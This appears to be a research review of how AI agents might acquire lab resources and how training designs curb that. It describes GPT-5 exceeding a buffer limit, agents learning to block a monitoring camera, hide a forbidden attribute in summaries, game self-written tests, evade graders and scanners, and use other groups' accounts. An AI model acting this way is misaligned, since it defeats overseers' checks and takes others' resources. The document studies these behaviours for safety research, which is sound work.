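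It is also hard to say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and a preprint of Jewett's study. The team also improved the DNA and the cell lysate at about the same time. In Buntz (2026), *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says that people chose the problem and set the limits on the experiments, while GPT-5 worked out the details. Buntz also reports that Jewett called the recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But before it had the preprint, GPT-5 had suggested replacing one expensive group of ingredients with cheaper precursors, a change central to Jewett's savings.

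### Who allots the reagents, machines and money

GPT-5 chose quantities of reagents from a list of those in stock. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols, loaded the materials and bought the supplies. Each round used between 32 and 146 plates. The robots were also a limited resource, and when the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubators for up to 30 hours.

GPT-5 had no action for buying reagents, but it suggested so many additions to the stock list in its notebook entries that the team had it rank them. Staff then bought those that were commercially available, which excluded most of the enzymes it proposed. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional reagents, and several ended up in the best recipes.

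In the causal diagram, a path ran from GPT-5's notebook through the staff to the reagent list, and then to the cost per gram. GPT-5 could therefore have had an incentive to influence what the laboratory bought. It did so openly, and the project benefited. Removing the notebook's influence on purchases would have meant doing without some of the ingredients in the best mixtures. Keeping staff in the path preserved most of the benefit and let them refuse.

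The project also shows why it matters what a score includes. GPT-5 could lower the cost per gram by adding expensive chemicals only if they produced enough extra protein to offset their cost. But the score included only the ingredients of each reaction, not the number of plates tested or the robots' time. Testing more plates would give GPT-5 more chances to find a cheap recipe without worsening its score. A system trained on that score could learn to economise on chemicals and still seek as much laboratory time as it could get.

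In one error, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of buffer in each well to make room for other reagents, and the mixtures exceeded the permitted total. The checking program missed the error, and staff later changed the program to catch it. Smith and colleagues treat this as one of two flawed designs among 480. A few extra microlitres is not a serious case of taking resources, but the error shows that a written limit protects a resource only if something enforces it.

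Other projects give the AI more control of the equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a common software standard for laboratory devices. According to its *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), agents can use the standard to run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, change settings during an experiment and recover from some hardware errors by themselves. Before making the standard public, Anthropic is sharing it with a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, partly to develop safety tests.

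*Claude entra in laboratorio*, published on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, describes a trial at Carnegie Mellon University in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 judged the result of an experiment inadequate, changed the procedure and ran a second experiment, which met the required standard. Nobody intervened before the second run. The agent therefore decided how much machine time and material to use, although presumably within what the researchers had set aside. In another project, Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 biological targets, and laboratory tests found successful designs for 14. According to TecnoAndroid, people kept control of access and infrastructure.

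Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, proposing a laboratory where software agents would themselves allocate instruments, models and reagents to the experiments with the highest expected value. At the highest of their four levels of autonomy, the system would also keep learning and improving itself. Allocating resources would then be one of the agent's ordinary actions, and it would learn from the results. This could save a lot of scheduling time, but training could also reinforce the agent's skill at getting equipment for its own experiments. A fixed overall budget would limit the total that several agents could use, but not how hard they competed for their shares.

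### Whether fixed data is enough

Training only on stored data, or offline training, looks safer than training in an automated laboratory. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues partly support this, since ordinary learners almost never acted on a benefit that their training did not take into account. But the researchers call offline training a "potentially brittle" way to hide an incentive, because a later change in the training method can reveal it. A developer can also change the model's setting after training by connecting it to tools.

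Suppose a developer trains a model only to imitate records of past research projects. A scaffold, ordinary program code, then calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it writes and shows it the results. The model's output could not affect a compute quota during training, but it can once the scaffold is able to place orders. If staff in the records used another group's account in 2 per cent of the cases where money ran short, an accurate imitator would do so about as often in similar cases. Over 50 independent cases, the chance that it does so at least once is about 64 per cent. Training neither rewarded the model for taking resources nor discouraged it from doing so.

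The model might also take resources that nobody in the records took, if it inferred that they would help it achieve an aim. The prompt could supply that aim, such as making as many discoveries as possible.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against treating such an aim as the model's own. He compares a model with a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Although he is writing about deception, the distinction applies equally well to resources. Where the aim came from makes little difference to a group that has lost its test budget, and Shkolnikov would probably agree, since he does not regard deceptive behaviour as harmless just because a prompt produced it. But it does affect the remedy, because rewriting the prompt may be enough if the aim came from there, whereas an aim learned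 in training could survive the change.

The available experiments don't isolate the effect of training only on fixed data. The models that took shortcuts in the office tests of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues were finished commercial products, which had almost certainly also been trained with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues tested models that hadn't been trained on human feedback, but those models only answered questions and had no tools. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 suggested obtaining useful supplies even though it received the laboratory's results only as data to read, but it had also had other kinds of training. A cleaner test would put a model trained only on stored text into a scaffold with a tight quota and an unguarded second account, then compare it with a copy that had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

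## Loss design: time horizon, graded steps and the cost of resources

A developer who trains an agent with rewards decides how much later results count, when to finalise the reward and how much to deduct for equipment. Each of these decisions can reduce what the agent gains by acquiring more machines.

### Discounting later results

The earlier calculation gave a discovery in the last week the same value as one in the first. Suppose instead that each week's results count γ times as much as those of the week before, and that the work has no final week. A system that makes r discoveries a week then scores

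r(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r/(1 − γ)

If it first spends k weeks obtaining machines and then works at m times its old rate, it scores

mγ^k × r/(1 − γ)

Acquiring the machines therefore pays when mγ^k > 1. If they double output (m = 2) and take ten weeks to get (k = 10), γ has to exceed about 0.933. If the work ends after 52 weeks, the threshold rises slightly, to about 0.936. It changes much more with the type of resource:

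| Resource | m | k (weeks) | Acquiring pays if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers with steeply falling returns | 1.23 | 10 | 0.979 |
| A second laboratory | 2 | 10 | 0.933 |
| Equipment that multiplies output tenfold | 10 | 10 | 0.794 |
| Another group's account, opened within a day | 2 | 1/7 | 0.008 |

A weekly discount factor of 0.93 would remove the reason to spend ten weeks equipping a laboratory, but almost any discount factor would leave the agent a reason to use a password that works today. Discounting also makes slow research less attractive. At 0.93, a 30-week trial worth five ordinary findings counts for about 0.57 of a finding at the start, so the agent would do better to make one ordinary finding now.

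A heavy discount can also make an agent more likely to accept shutdown, since it loses little by giving up distant rewards. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy that scores within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state, such as being switched off, in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided the policy does not "play dead".

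An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A tiny change in the agent's environment, such as a software update that adds a sleep mode from which the agent can wake itself, can turn a safe agent into one that never shuts down. Gunter and colleagues also assume that the agent nearly maximises a known reward, so their result does not cover an agent that has learned a different goal.

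### Why a short horizon can produce a far-sighted system

Developers train language models to predict one word at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that works over long periods. The discount factor is part of the calculation that adjusts the network's weights, so it affects which actions training strengthens, but it does not limit how far ahead the finished network can plan.

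A model that imitates scientists may apply for equipment it will need in two years, because scientists do. A supervisor may also give this week's work a high grade because it should be useful next year. Training then reinforces long-term investment even with the discount factor γ at zero, because the grade already includes the expected future benefit. Goals that extend beyond the episode may also survive from earlier training. Krueger and colleagues found that copying the best-performing agents can reward investments that each agent's own training ignores.

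A short horizon in the loss therefore removes only one source of pressure, which is that training strengthens actions because of rewards that arrive later. Removing it still matters for an agent that would otherwise learn, over thousands of episodes, that securing machines early leads to more findings.

### Grading each step

With an *outcome-based* reward, the antibiotic agent is scored on whether its compounds kill bacteria in the final check. If the reward is *process-based*, an overseer grades each step, such as choosing a compound, ordering a test or asking for a larger budget, and can penalise the agent for using another group's account even if that leads to a good drug.

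Grading each step does not by itself make an agent focus on the short term. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the grades, so an agent can accept a bad grade now for better ones later, for instance by stopping work to obtain a machine.

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a method from Google DeepMind that stops this. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s that maximises

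r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's opinion of the action:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Training makes each action more or less likely based only on the reward and approval for that step. The agent can still learn to make long-term investments, but only those the overseer judges worthwhile in advance.

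Suppose the antibiotic agent can run another test for an immediate reward of 1, ask for more machine time, or copy a colleague's password. The request and the password both earn nothing at once, but the overseer values the request at 3, and the password would bring 6 points in later steps. Ordinary training favours the password. Under MONA, the test scores 1, the request scores 3 and the password scores whatever value the overseer gives it. Even if the overseer doesn't realise what the agent is doing and gives the password a neutral 0, it still ranks last. MONA can therefore work without the overseer recognising a theft, as long as the overseer doesn't mistake one for a good idea.

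Farquhar and colleagues confirm this with the causal diagrams described earlier. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments where an agent could prepare in one step for an undeserved reward in a later one. None of the environments involved acquiring equipment, but stealing a machine to use later would be the same kind of preparation. Both kinds of training used the same rewards, so any difference in the results came from how far ahead each one optimised.

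In the programming experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct test cases, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very simple test cases and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both models tried writing overly simple test cases during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this strategy.

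In the loan test, Gemini rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Under MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

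The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a simple grid with two boxes, and the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode after the first box. An agent could earn two points by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents trained with a longer horizon learned to block the camera.

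The grid also showed why developers might want a longer horizon. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any cheating. A developer could look for such a horizon in a small grid, where cheating is easy to see, but finding one for a research agent would be much harder.

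### What approval can depend on

An overseer of research may want to see a plan's results before approving it, but this can bring back the problem MONA was meant to solve. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking how good the copy's loan decision was. The model being trained learned once again to hide the applicant's nationality in its summary, because this helped the fixed copy make the decision that earned the most reward.

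The same could happen with equipment. If the overseer runs each research plan in an accurate simulator and approves the plans that produce the most discoveries, a plan that begins by borrowing another group's machines will get high approval. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without observing what it leads to. A prediction market might make better forecasts, but its traders could correctly predict that a plan will score well without revealing that it relies on theft.

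MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming test, the model could have written code that listed the expected answers. A research agent might start a job on somebody else's account and receive the results within the same step. Developers have to make the steps short enough for the overseer to judge each one, which takes more of the overseer's time.

MONA also reduces performance. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a winning-side move that experts at first took for a mistake. A MONA agent would have had little chance of learning that move, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance. In research, a MONA agent might similarly miss an odd-looking experiment that turns out to be important. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check. They do not recommend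 it for present systems, and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

Developers commonly use one part of MONA, immediate approval, when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies. Training agents on whole projects moves away from this, because the reward then depends on the final result.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a trained model gives the approval. Heath checked the original team's published data and found that the ordinary agent had cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs and the MONA agent in none. He then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. His best agent with these classifiers never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval.

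The low figure may be weak evidence about learned approval, because Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has had little chance to learn to block a camera. These runs can't show whether cheating would return with full training. In another experiment, the original team started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. That is better evidence that the method changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

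### A reward fixed before the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a short horizon with a physical barrier. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

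BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It could persuade the operator to go out and buy a thousand processors, but the episode's rewards are fixed by the time the operator leaves. In terms of the four links, resources from outside the room don't raise the score, because they arrive too late to count. The agent could still have a reason to seek control over things inside the room.

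At first, a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the mentor taking over falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than the mentor, and suggest that an operator who supplied enough data about cancer might receive proposals for groundbreaking research.

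Proving that BoMAI is unambitious is harder, because the agent has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. Suppose it suspects that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It might then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number. Both explanations of the reward fit everything the agent has seen, as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

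Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving less weight to explanations that need more memory during an episode. An explanation that uses ℓ units of memory gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, needing 20 extra units cuts an explanation's starting weight to about a millionth. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so the agent should come to favour explanations in which nothing outside matters until the episode is over. Their theorem is that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless explanations approaches one as β approaches zero.

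The theorem assumes that the true explanation of the world is among those the agent considers, which requires so many explanations that no real computer could run BoMAI. It also assumes that harmful explanations that predict accurately need more memory than the true one. To support this, Cohen and colleagues show that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory, but this is only loosely related to the claim. The proof further assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Finally, the theorem holds only "eventually", with no date given, so the agent might have dangerous beliefs in its early episodes.

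The sealed room seriously restricts scientific work. An experiment that takes three months outside can't affect the reward unless the operator stays locked in for three months and receives the results, and receiving them would break the seal. BoMAI would suit mathematics or the analysis of existing data much better than the search for a new antibiotic.

The operator also has to reward a research proposal before anyone has tried it, so BoMAI gains by being convincing, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this by trial and error, for instance by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal. Their confidence seems reasonable when the proposal is a proof that others can check. It is less reassuring when someone has to carry out the proposal to learn whether it is safe, because an agent indifferent to the outside world has no reason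 to leave out a dangerous step.

### Charging for what the agent uses

A more practical approach is to let the agent use outside resources but subtract their cost from its score:

R − λC

The agent maximises R − λC, where R is the reward for discoveries, C is the amount of resources used and λ is the penalty for each unit. It gains by using more resources only while an extra unit adds more than λ to R.

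Suppose C units of computing produce 10 × C^0.3 discoveries, so that doubling the computing raises output by about 23 per cent. If the agent's score is reduced by 0.1 discoveries for each unit it uses, the score is highest at about 129 units. If the deduction is 0.2, the best amount falls to about 48. Without a deduction, more computing would always raise the score, so the agent's open-ended goal would have no stopping point. The developer can raise the deduction until the agent's use fits the laboratory's budget.

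However, the penalty applies only to resource use that the developer measures. Suppose the meter records only hours on the agent's own account. An hour there adds v to the reward and incurs a penalty of λ, for a net gain of v − λ, while an hour on a colleague's account gains the full v. If the agent's own account has spare hours, the agent has no reason to prefer the colleague's account until the developer introduces the penalty. It then gains λ for every hour it moves there, so a penalty meant to discourage acquisition gives the agent a reason to steal.

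The agent could also pass work to people, whose time the formula doesn't count, or use a free online service. The score in the Ginkgo project similarly left out the robots' time. Adding missing resources to C helps, but the developer has to think of each one first.

Audits can close part of the gap. If an audit finds a fraction d of the unmetered hours and each hour found incurs a penalty F, the agent does better using metered hours when dF > λ. With λ = 0.1 and d = 0.05, F must be more than 2, which is twenty times λ. This works only if the agent can't tell which hours the auditors will miss. It is safer for the owner of the machines to record their use and refuse access to anyone without permission, because this protection doesn't depend on the score.

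### Settling for enough

A developer could also reward the agent for reaching a target and give nothing for exceeding it. Economists call this *satisficing*. An agent rewarded only for reaching 60 discoveries in a year would have no use for machines that could bring it to 200.

Whether it would still take machines depends on the target. In the earlier 52-week example, working with the existing machines produced 52 discoveries, asking for more produced 75 on average, and taking them unnoticed produced 84. With a target of 50, all three plans are good enough. With a target of 60, the existing machines are not enough, so it would have to acquire more, either by asking or by taking them.

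An agent with a low target can still have reason to acquire resources if it tries to make success as likely as possible. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of making 50 discoveries with its own machines and a 99 per cent chance with somebody else's. It does better by taking those machines, even though it has no use for a fifty-first discovery. The agent that kept checking its 32 paperclips did so for the same reason.

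A different kind of satisficer accepts the first plan it finds that seems good enough. It neither prefers nor avoids the plan with the stolen machines, so it will carry out that plan if its search happens to find it first. Its behaviour therefore depends on how it generates candidate plans.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. A quantilizer draws on a source of plans that are usually acceptable, such as a model that imitates careful researchers. It ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

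Let B(a) be the probability that the source would produce plan a. The quantilizer gives each plan in the top fraction a probability of B(a)/q, because it spreads the whole of its choice over a set that had a total probability of only q. It gives every other plan zero. For every plan, then,

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that a plan causes, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all plans gives

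E_Q[c] ≤ E_B[c]/q

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what the source would cause, or 100 times at q = 0.01. If a plan falls on the edge of the top fraction, the quantilizer counts only part of it, and the bound still holds. Nobody has to know what the harm is or how to measure it, so the bound covers the colleague's account even if nobody put it in C, whereas a priced budget would miss it.

The bound's usefulness depends on the source. If one plan in 100,000 involves taking another group's machines, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 decisions. If 2 per cent of the plans do, as with the laboratory records in the previous section, the bound allows it to take machines every time. It might well do so, because plans with extra machines would tend to score highest and could fill the top 1 per cent.

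The bound also weakens over repeated decisions. If the chance of theft is 1 in 1,000 per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions has about a 63 per cent chance of stealing at least once. A larger q lowers the risk but makes the agent act more like the ordinary researcher it imitates, so it finds fewer unusually good plans.

A developer can get much the same effect by having a model write n plans and carrying out the one with the highest score. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its probability is at most n times what it was in a single attempt. Choosing the best of 100 plans has the same limit, a 100-fold increase. The scores may still be wrong, but a search of only 100 plans has fewer chances to find one that exploits the error.

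### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

Turner, whose power-seeking theorems appeared earlier, also worked on a way to discourage agents from gaining power. In *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, the agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals. With n of these auxiliary goals, the score for an action is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

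Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Taking the absolute value makes gains count as much as losses, so the agent is penalised for acquiring a machine as well as for breaking one. Some versions rescale the penalty to suit the environment.

Suppose a key to the next laboratory would raise the score the agent could achieve on one auxiliary goal from 4 to 6 and on another from 3 to 7, and leave a third at 5. The average change across the three goals is 2. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for taking the key is 1 point, so the agent takes it only if the next laboratory adds more than 1 point to its main score. The goals in the penalty don't have to include anything people care about. Turner reports that agents penalised using randomly generated goals also behaved cautiously and still completed the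 task.

In Turner's first experiments, AUP agents completed tasks on small grids while keeping their options open. Later experiments used more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a careless agent can disrupt patterns unrelated to its task. According to Turner, AUP reduced side effects there without making the agents worse at their tasks. These results, collected in 2022, come from simulated agents with clearly defined actions and do not show how the method would work for a language model with access to a company's passwords.

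One known gap in the formula is that it compares each action with doing nothing for a single step, so taking a resource that was already within reach adds little to the penalty. If an unlocked machine is worth 100 points to an auxiliary goal, and waiting one step reduces that to 99, taking the machine now changes the total by only 1. The penalty is therefore much better at stopping the agent from opening up a new source of power than from using one that was already available.

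An agent could also set up a second program that controls the machines to serve the main goal, which may hardly change the agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. And if the auxiliary goals are badly chosen, processors might not be useful for any of them. Developers can reduce these problems with a different comparison or a wider set of goals, but an agent trained on the score would then have a reason to find whatever the new version leaves out.

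### Whether language models keep to a limit

All these designs assume that a system responds to the limits in its score. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respond to a limit given in an ordinary instruction. The study used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, and ran each test ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model read the current figures and its latest reward, then chose how much to consume or harvest.

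Both models could usually keep a single figure near its target. When they had to do this for two independent figures, they often began well and then drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to a figure that was already about 300 too high. It then added 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with only a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the figure was 10,984 above its target.

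Another test let the models divide up to ten units between two goals, with each extra unit of the same goal worth less than the one before, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits but gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint to balance the goals helped considerably, though some runs still ended the same way.

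Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may start to copy their own recent actions. This fits the run better than their other suggestion, that the models fall back on maximising without limit. The amounts 15, 20 and 25 form a series, and a model trained to continue text would be likely to write 30 next. A system maximising reward would have stopped, because the reward fell as the figure moved away from its target, and the models could read the reward.

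The cause of overspending matters when setting a budget. A model that overspends because it is repeating itself isn't working towards anything, so it probably won't look for a way round a limit on its account. It could still run up an enormous bill, but closing the account would stop it. An agent that was trying to acquire machines might look for another account.

The tests are small, and the paper gives examples of failures instead of overall failure rates. The models are also well behind the best current ones. The forum version, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, cites related work in which language models playing slot machines went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own targets and bet sizes. The office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used newer models, which mostly followed the rules, but those tests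 measured whether models take forbidden shortcuts, not whether they stop at the right point.

### Training agents to stay within their scope

Developers of language-model agents commonly write down what an agent may do, train it on examples of staying within those limits, and then use reinforcement learning in which a grader gives lower scores to actions outside the assignment. This penalises acquiring resources without authorisation, whereas a resource budget in the loss penalises using them. How well it works depends on which unauthorised actions the grader detects.

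Suppose using another group's account adds 1 point to the reward, and the grader detects it half the time and subtracts 4. The agent loses 1 point on average, so training weakens the habit. A less obvious way to use the account, which the grader detects only 10 per cent of the time, would gain 0.6 points on average. Training would strengthen that method if the agent ever tried it. The grader would then record fewer violations while the agent got better at hiding them.

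Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent trained to make money discovers that it can do so by sending out malicious software. A simple scanner would catch the first attempts. If developers then trained the agent against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Developers can avoid some of the danger by keeping one monitor out of training and using it only to check the results.

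An agent's incentive to stay in scope also depends on how developers combine its grades. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that an early Anthropic method added helpfulness and harmlessness together with fixed weights. Under a simple sum, 10 points for results and none for staying in scope equal 5 points for each, so one more point for results would make leaving scope the higher-scoring choice. If the developer adds the square roots instead, the even split scores about 4.5 and the uneven one about 3.2. The agent would then need 20 points for results to make up for having none for scope. A rule that any violation brings the total to zero would remove the incentive to trade scope for results, but only for violations that the grader detects.

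The agent also needs an acceptable option when it can't finish a task. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and a detected violation loses 1. If the agent has a 70 per cent chance of getting away with a violation that completes the task, trying it earns 0.4 on average. A report that the task is blocked has to earn more than that, or training will favour the violation. But if the approved method works 60 per cent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, a report worth more than 0.6 would teach the agent to give up before trying that method. In this example the developer has to set the reward for an honest report between 0.4 and 0.6, and the right range will differ between tasks.

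## Predictors trained without regard to outcomes

Developers who train an agent with MONA, or penalise it for using machine time, try to limit what it can gain from extra equipment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has instead proposed that the most capable part of a research system shouldn't be an agent. That part would answer questions with probabilities, and its training would never depend on what those answers led to.

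### A system that answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Their design, Scientist AI, would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could do almost nothing except report a probability.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weighs them against one another. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the weighted theories to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, it might give a probability of 0.3 that a certain compound kills a certain bacterium. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions.

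Bengio and colleagues expected scientists to use these probabilities to choose experiments, making reinforcement-learning agents unnecessary for discovery. They thought the system could also check the actions of riskier AI agents, or help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. They expected it to become safer with more computing, because each question has a single correct probability given the data, and more computing brings the system's answer closer to it.

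### Claims and observations

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The central component is now a neural network called the predictor. A second network, the explainer, suggests hypotheses for the predictor to evaluate.

An ordinary language model may produce requests for more machines just by imitating scientists. In the new design, software turns every source into a statement that is either true or false, and marks it as an observation or a claim. Only direct measurements, the outputs of completed computations and proven statements count as observations. Anything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. A notebook entry reading "we need a second incubator" might become "on 4 March, Dr Lee wrote that her group needed a second incubator". The predictor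 learns to explain why Lee wrote that, rather than to produce similar requests.

When a record contains a claim, the explainer has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. If three laboratories report that a compound kills bacteria, the compound may work, the samples may have been contaminated, or the laboratories may have copied one another. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the best explanation, because one fact can explain many reports. They say that developers should test this assumption, which is plausible in chemistry, where measurements help to settle what is true, but less certain in subjects where almost all the data are opinions.

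The training target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a starting estimate and the data together justify. Suppose the starting estimate, or *prior*, is a 10 per cent chance that the compound works. A test comes out positive 90 per cent of the time if it works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. After one positive result, the posterior is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

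A second independent positive result raises the probability to about 69 per cent. Training reduces an error score that reaches zero only if the predictor gives the correct posterior for every question. No computer could work out all these posteriors exactly, so a real predictor would approximate them. Even a perfect predictor could be wrong about the world if the data were poor.

### What the training rules out

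Training is *consequence-invariant* when the effects of a system's deployed outputs never influence its updates or selection. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the error score, the update rule and the choice among saved versions, none of which may reward, penalise or rank a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers.

Training without regard to outcomes excludes reinforcement learning that rewards the antibiotic agent for successful compounds, and training on human feedback, which rewards an answer for its effect on the person rating it. MONA is also excluded, because the overseer's approval depends on how useful an action is likely to be. Developers also can't copy the learners that perform best in use, as the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues did, or keep whichever version makes the most accurate forecasts after release. Nor can they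 train the predictor to prefer safe outcomes, because that would give it an incentive to adjust its answers to bring those outcomes about.

The rule restricts where rewards come from, so it still allows some reinforcement-learning algorithms. For example, developers could reward the explainer for finding hypotheses that account for a fixed dataset. The predictor can also learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers. Training penalises it for forecasting those consequences wrongly, but not for causing them. Developers may add results observed after release to a later run's dataset as ordinary records. Predictors could still be selected for their effects between runs, for example if a company keeps funding the versions its customers like best, even if no training code mentions those effects.

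The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For a predictor Q, an error score J and a training process ν, the definition requires

J(Q) = J(σQ) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Training must therefore treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Publishing any forecast from 25 to 75 per cent for the chance of a rise makes that the actual chance. A predictor could steer the number towards +10 by forecasting 75 per cent below +10 and 25 per cent above it, and every forecast would be accurate. A predictor with the same symmetry as the training can't do this, because if it forecasts 75 per cent at +5 it has to forecast 25 per cent at −5.

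The predictor could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping up and down doesn't change zero. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse. A laboratory with a thousand extra processors has no obvious symmetric counterpart, so the formal definition may do little to prevent resource acquisition. The simpler rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its predictions matters more here.

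### The safety bound

People have to decide what counts as harm. Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how likely that harm is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. The guardrail compares the two probabilities using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold that answer.

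Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. The limit covers the whole period of use, and the ideal posterior supplies the probabilities. Their Theorem 5.26 sorts predictors into bands with similar error scores. At any step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the overall chance is an average over the bands, and the chance within each band is at most C × R, but showing that C and R are small is harder.

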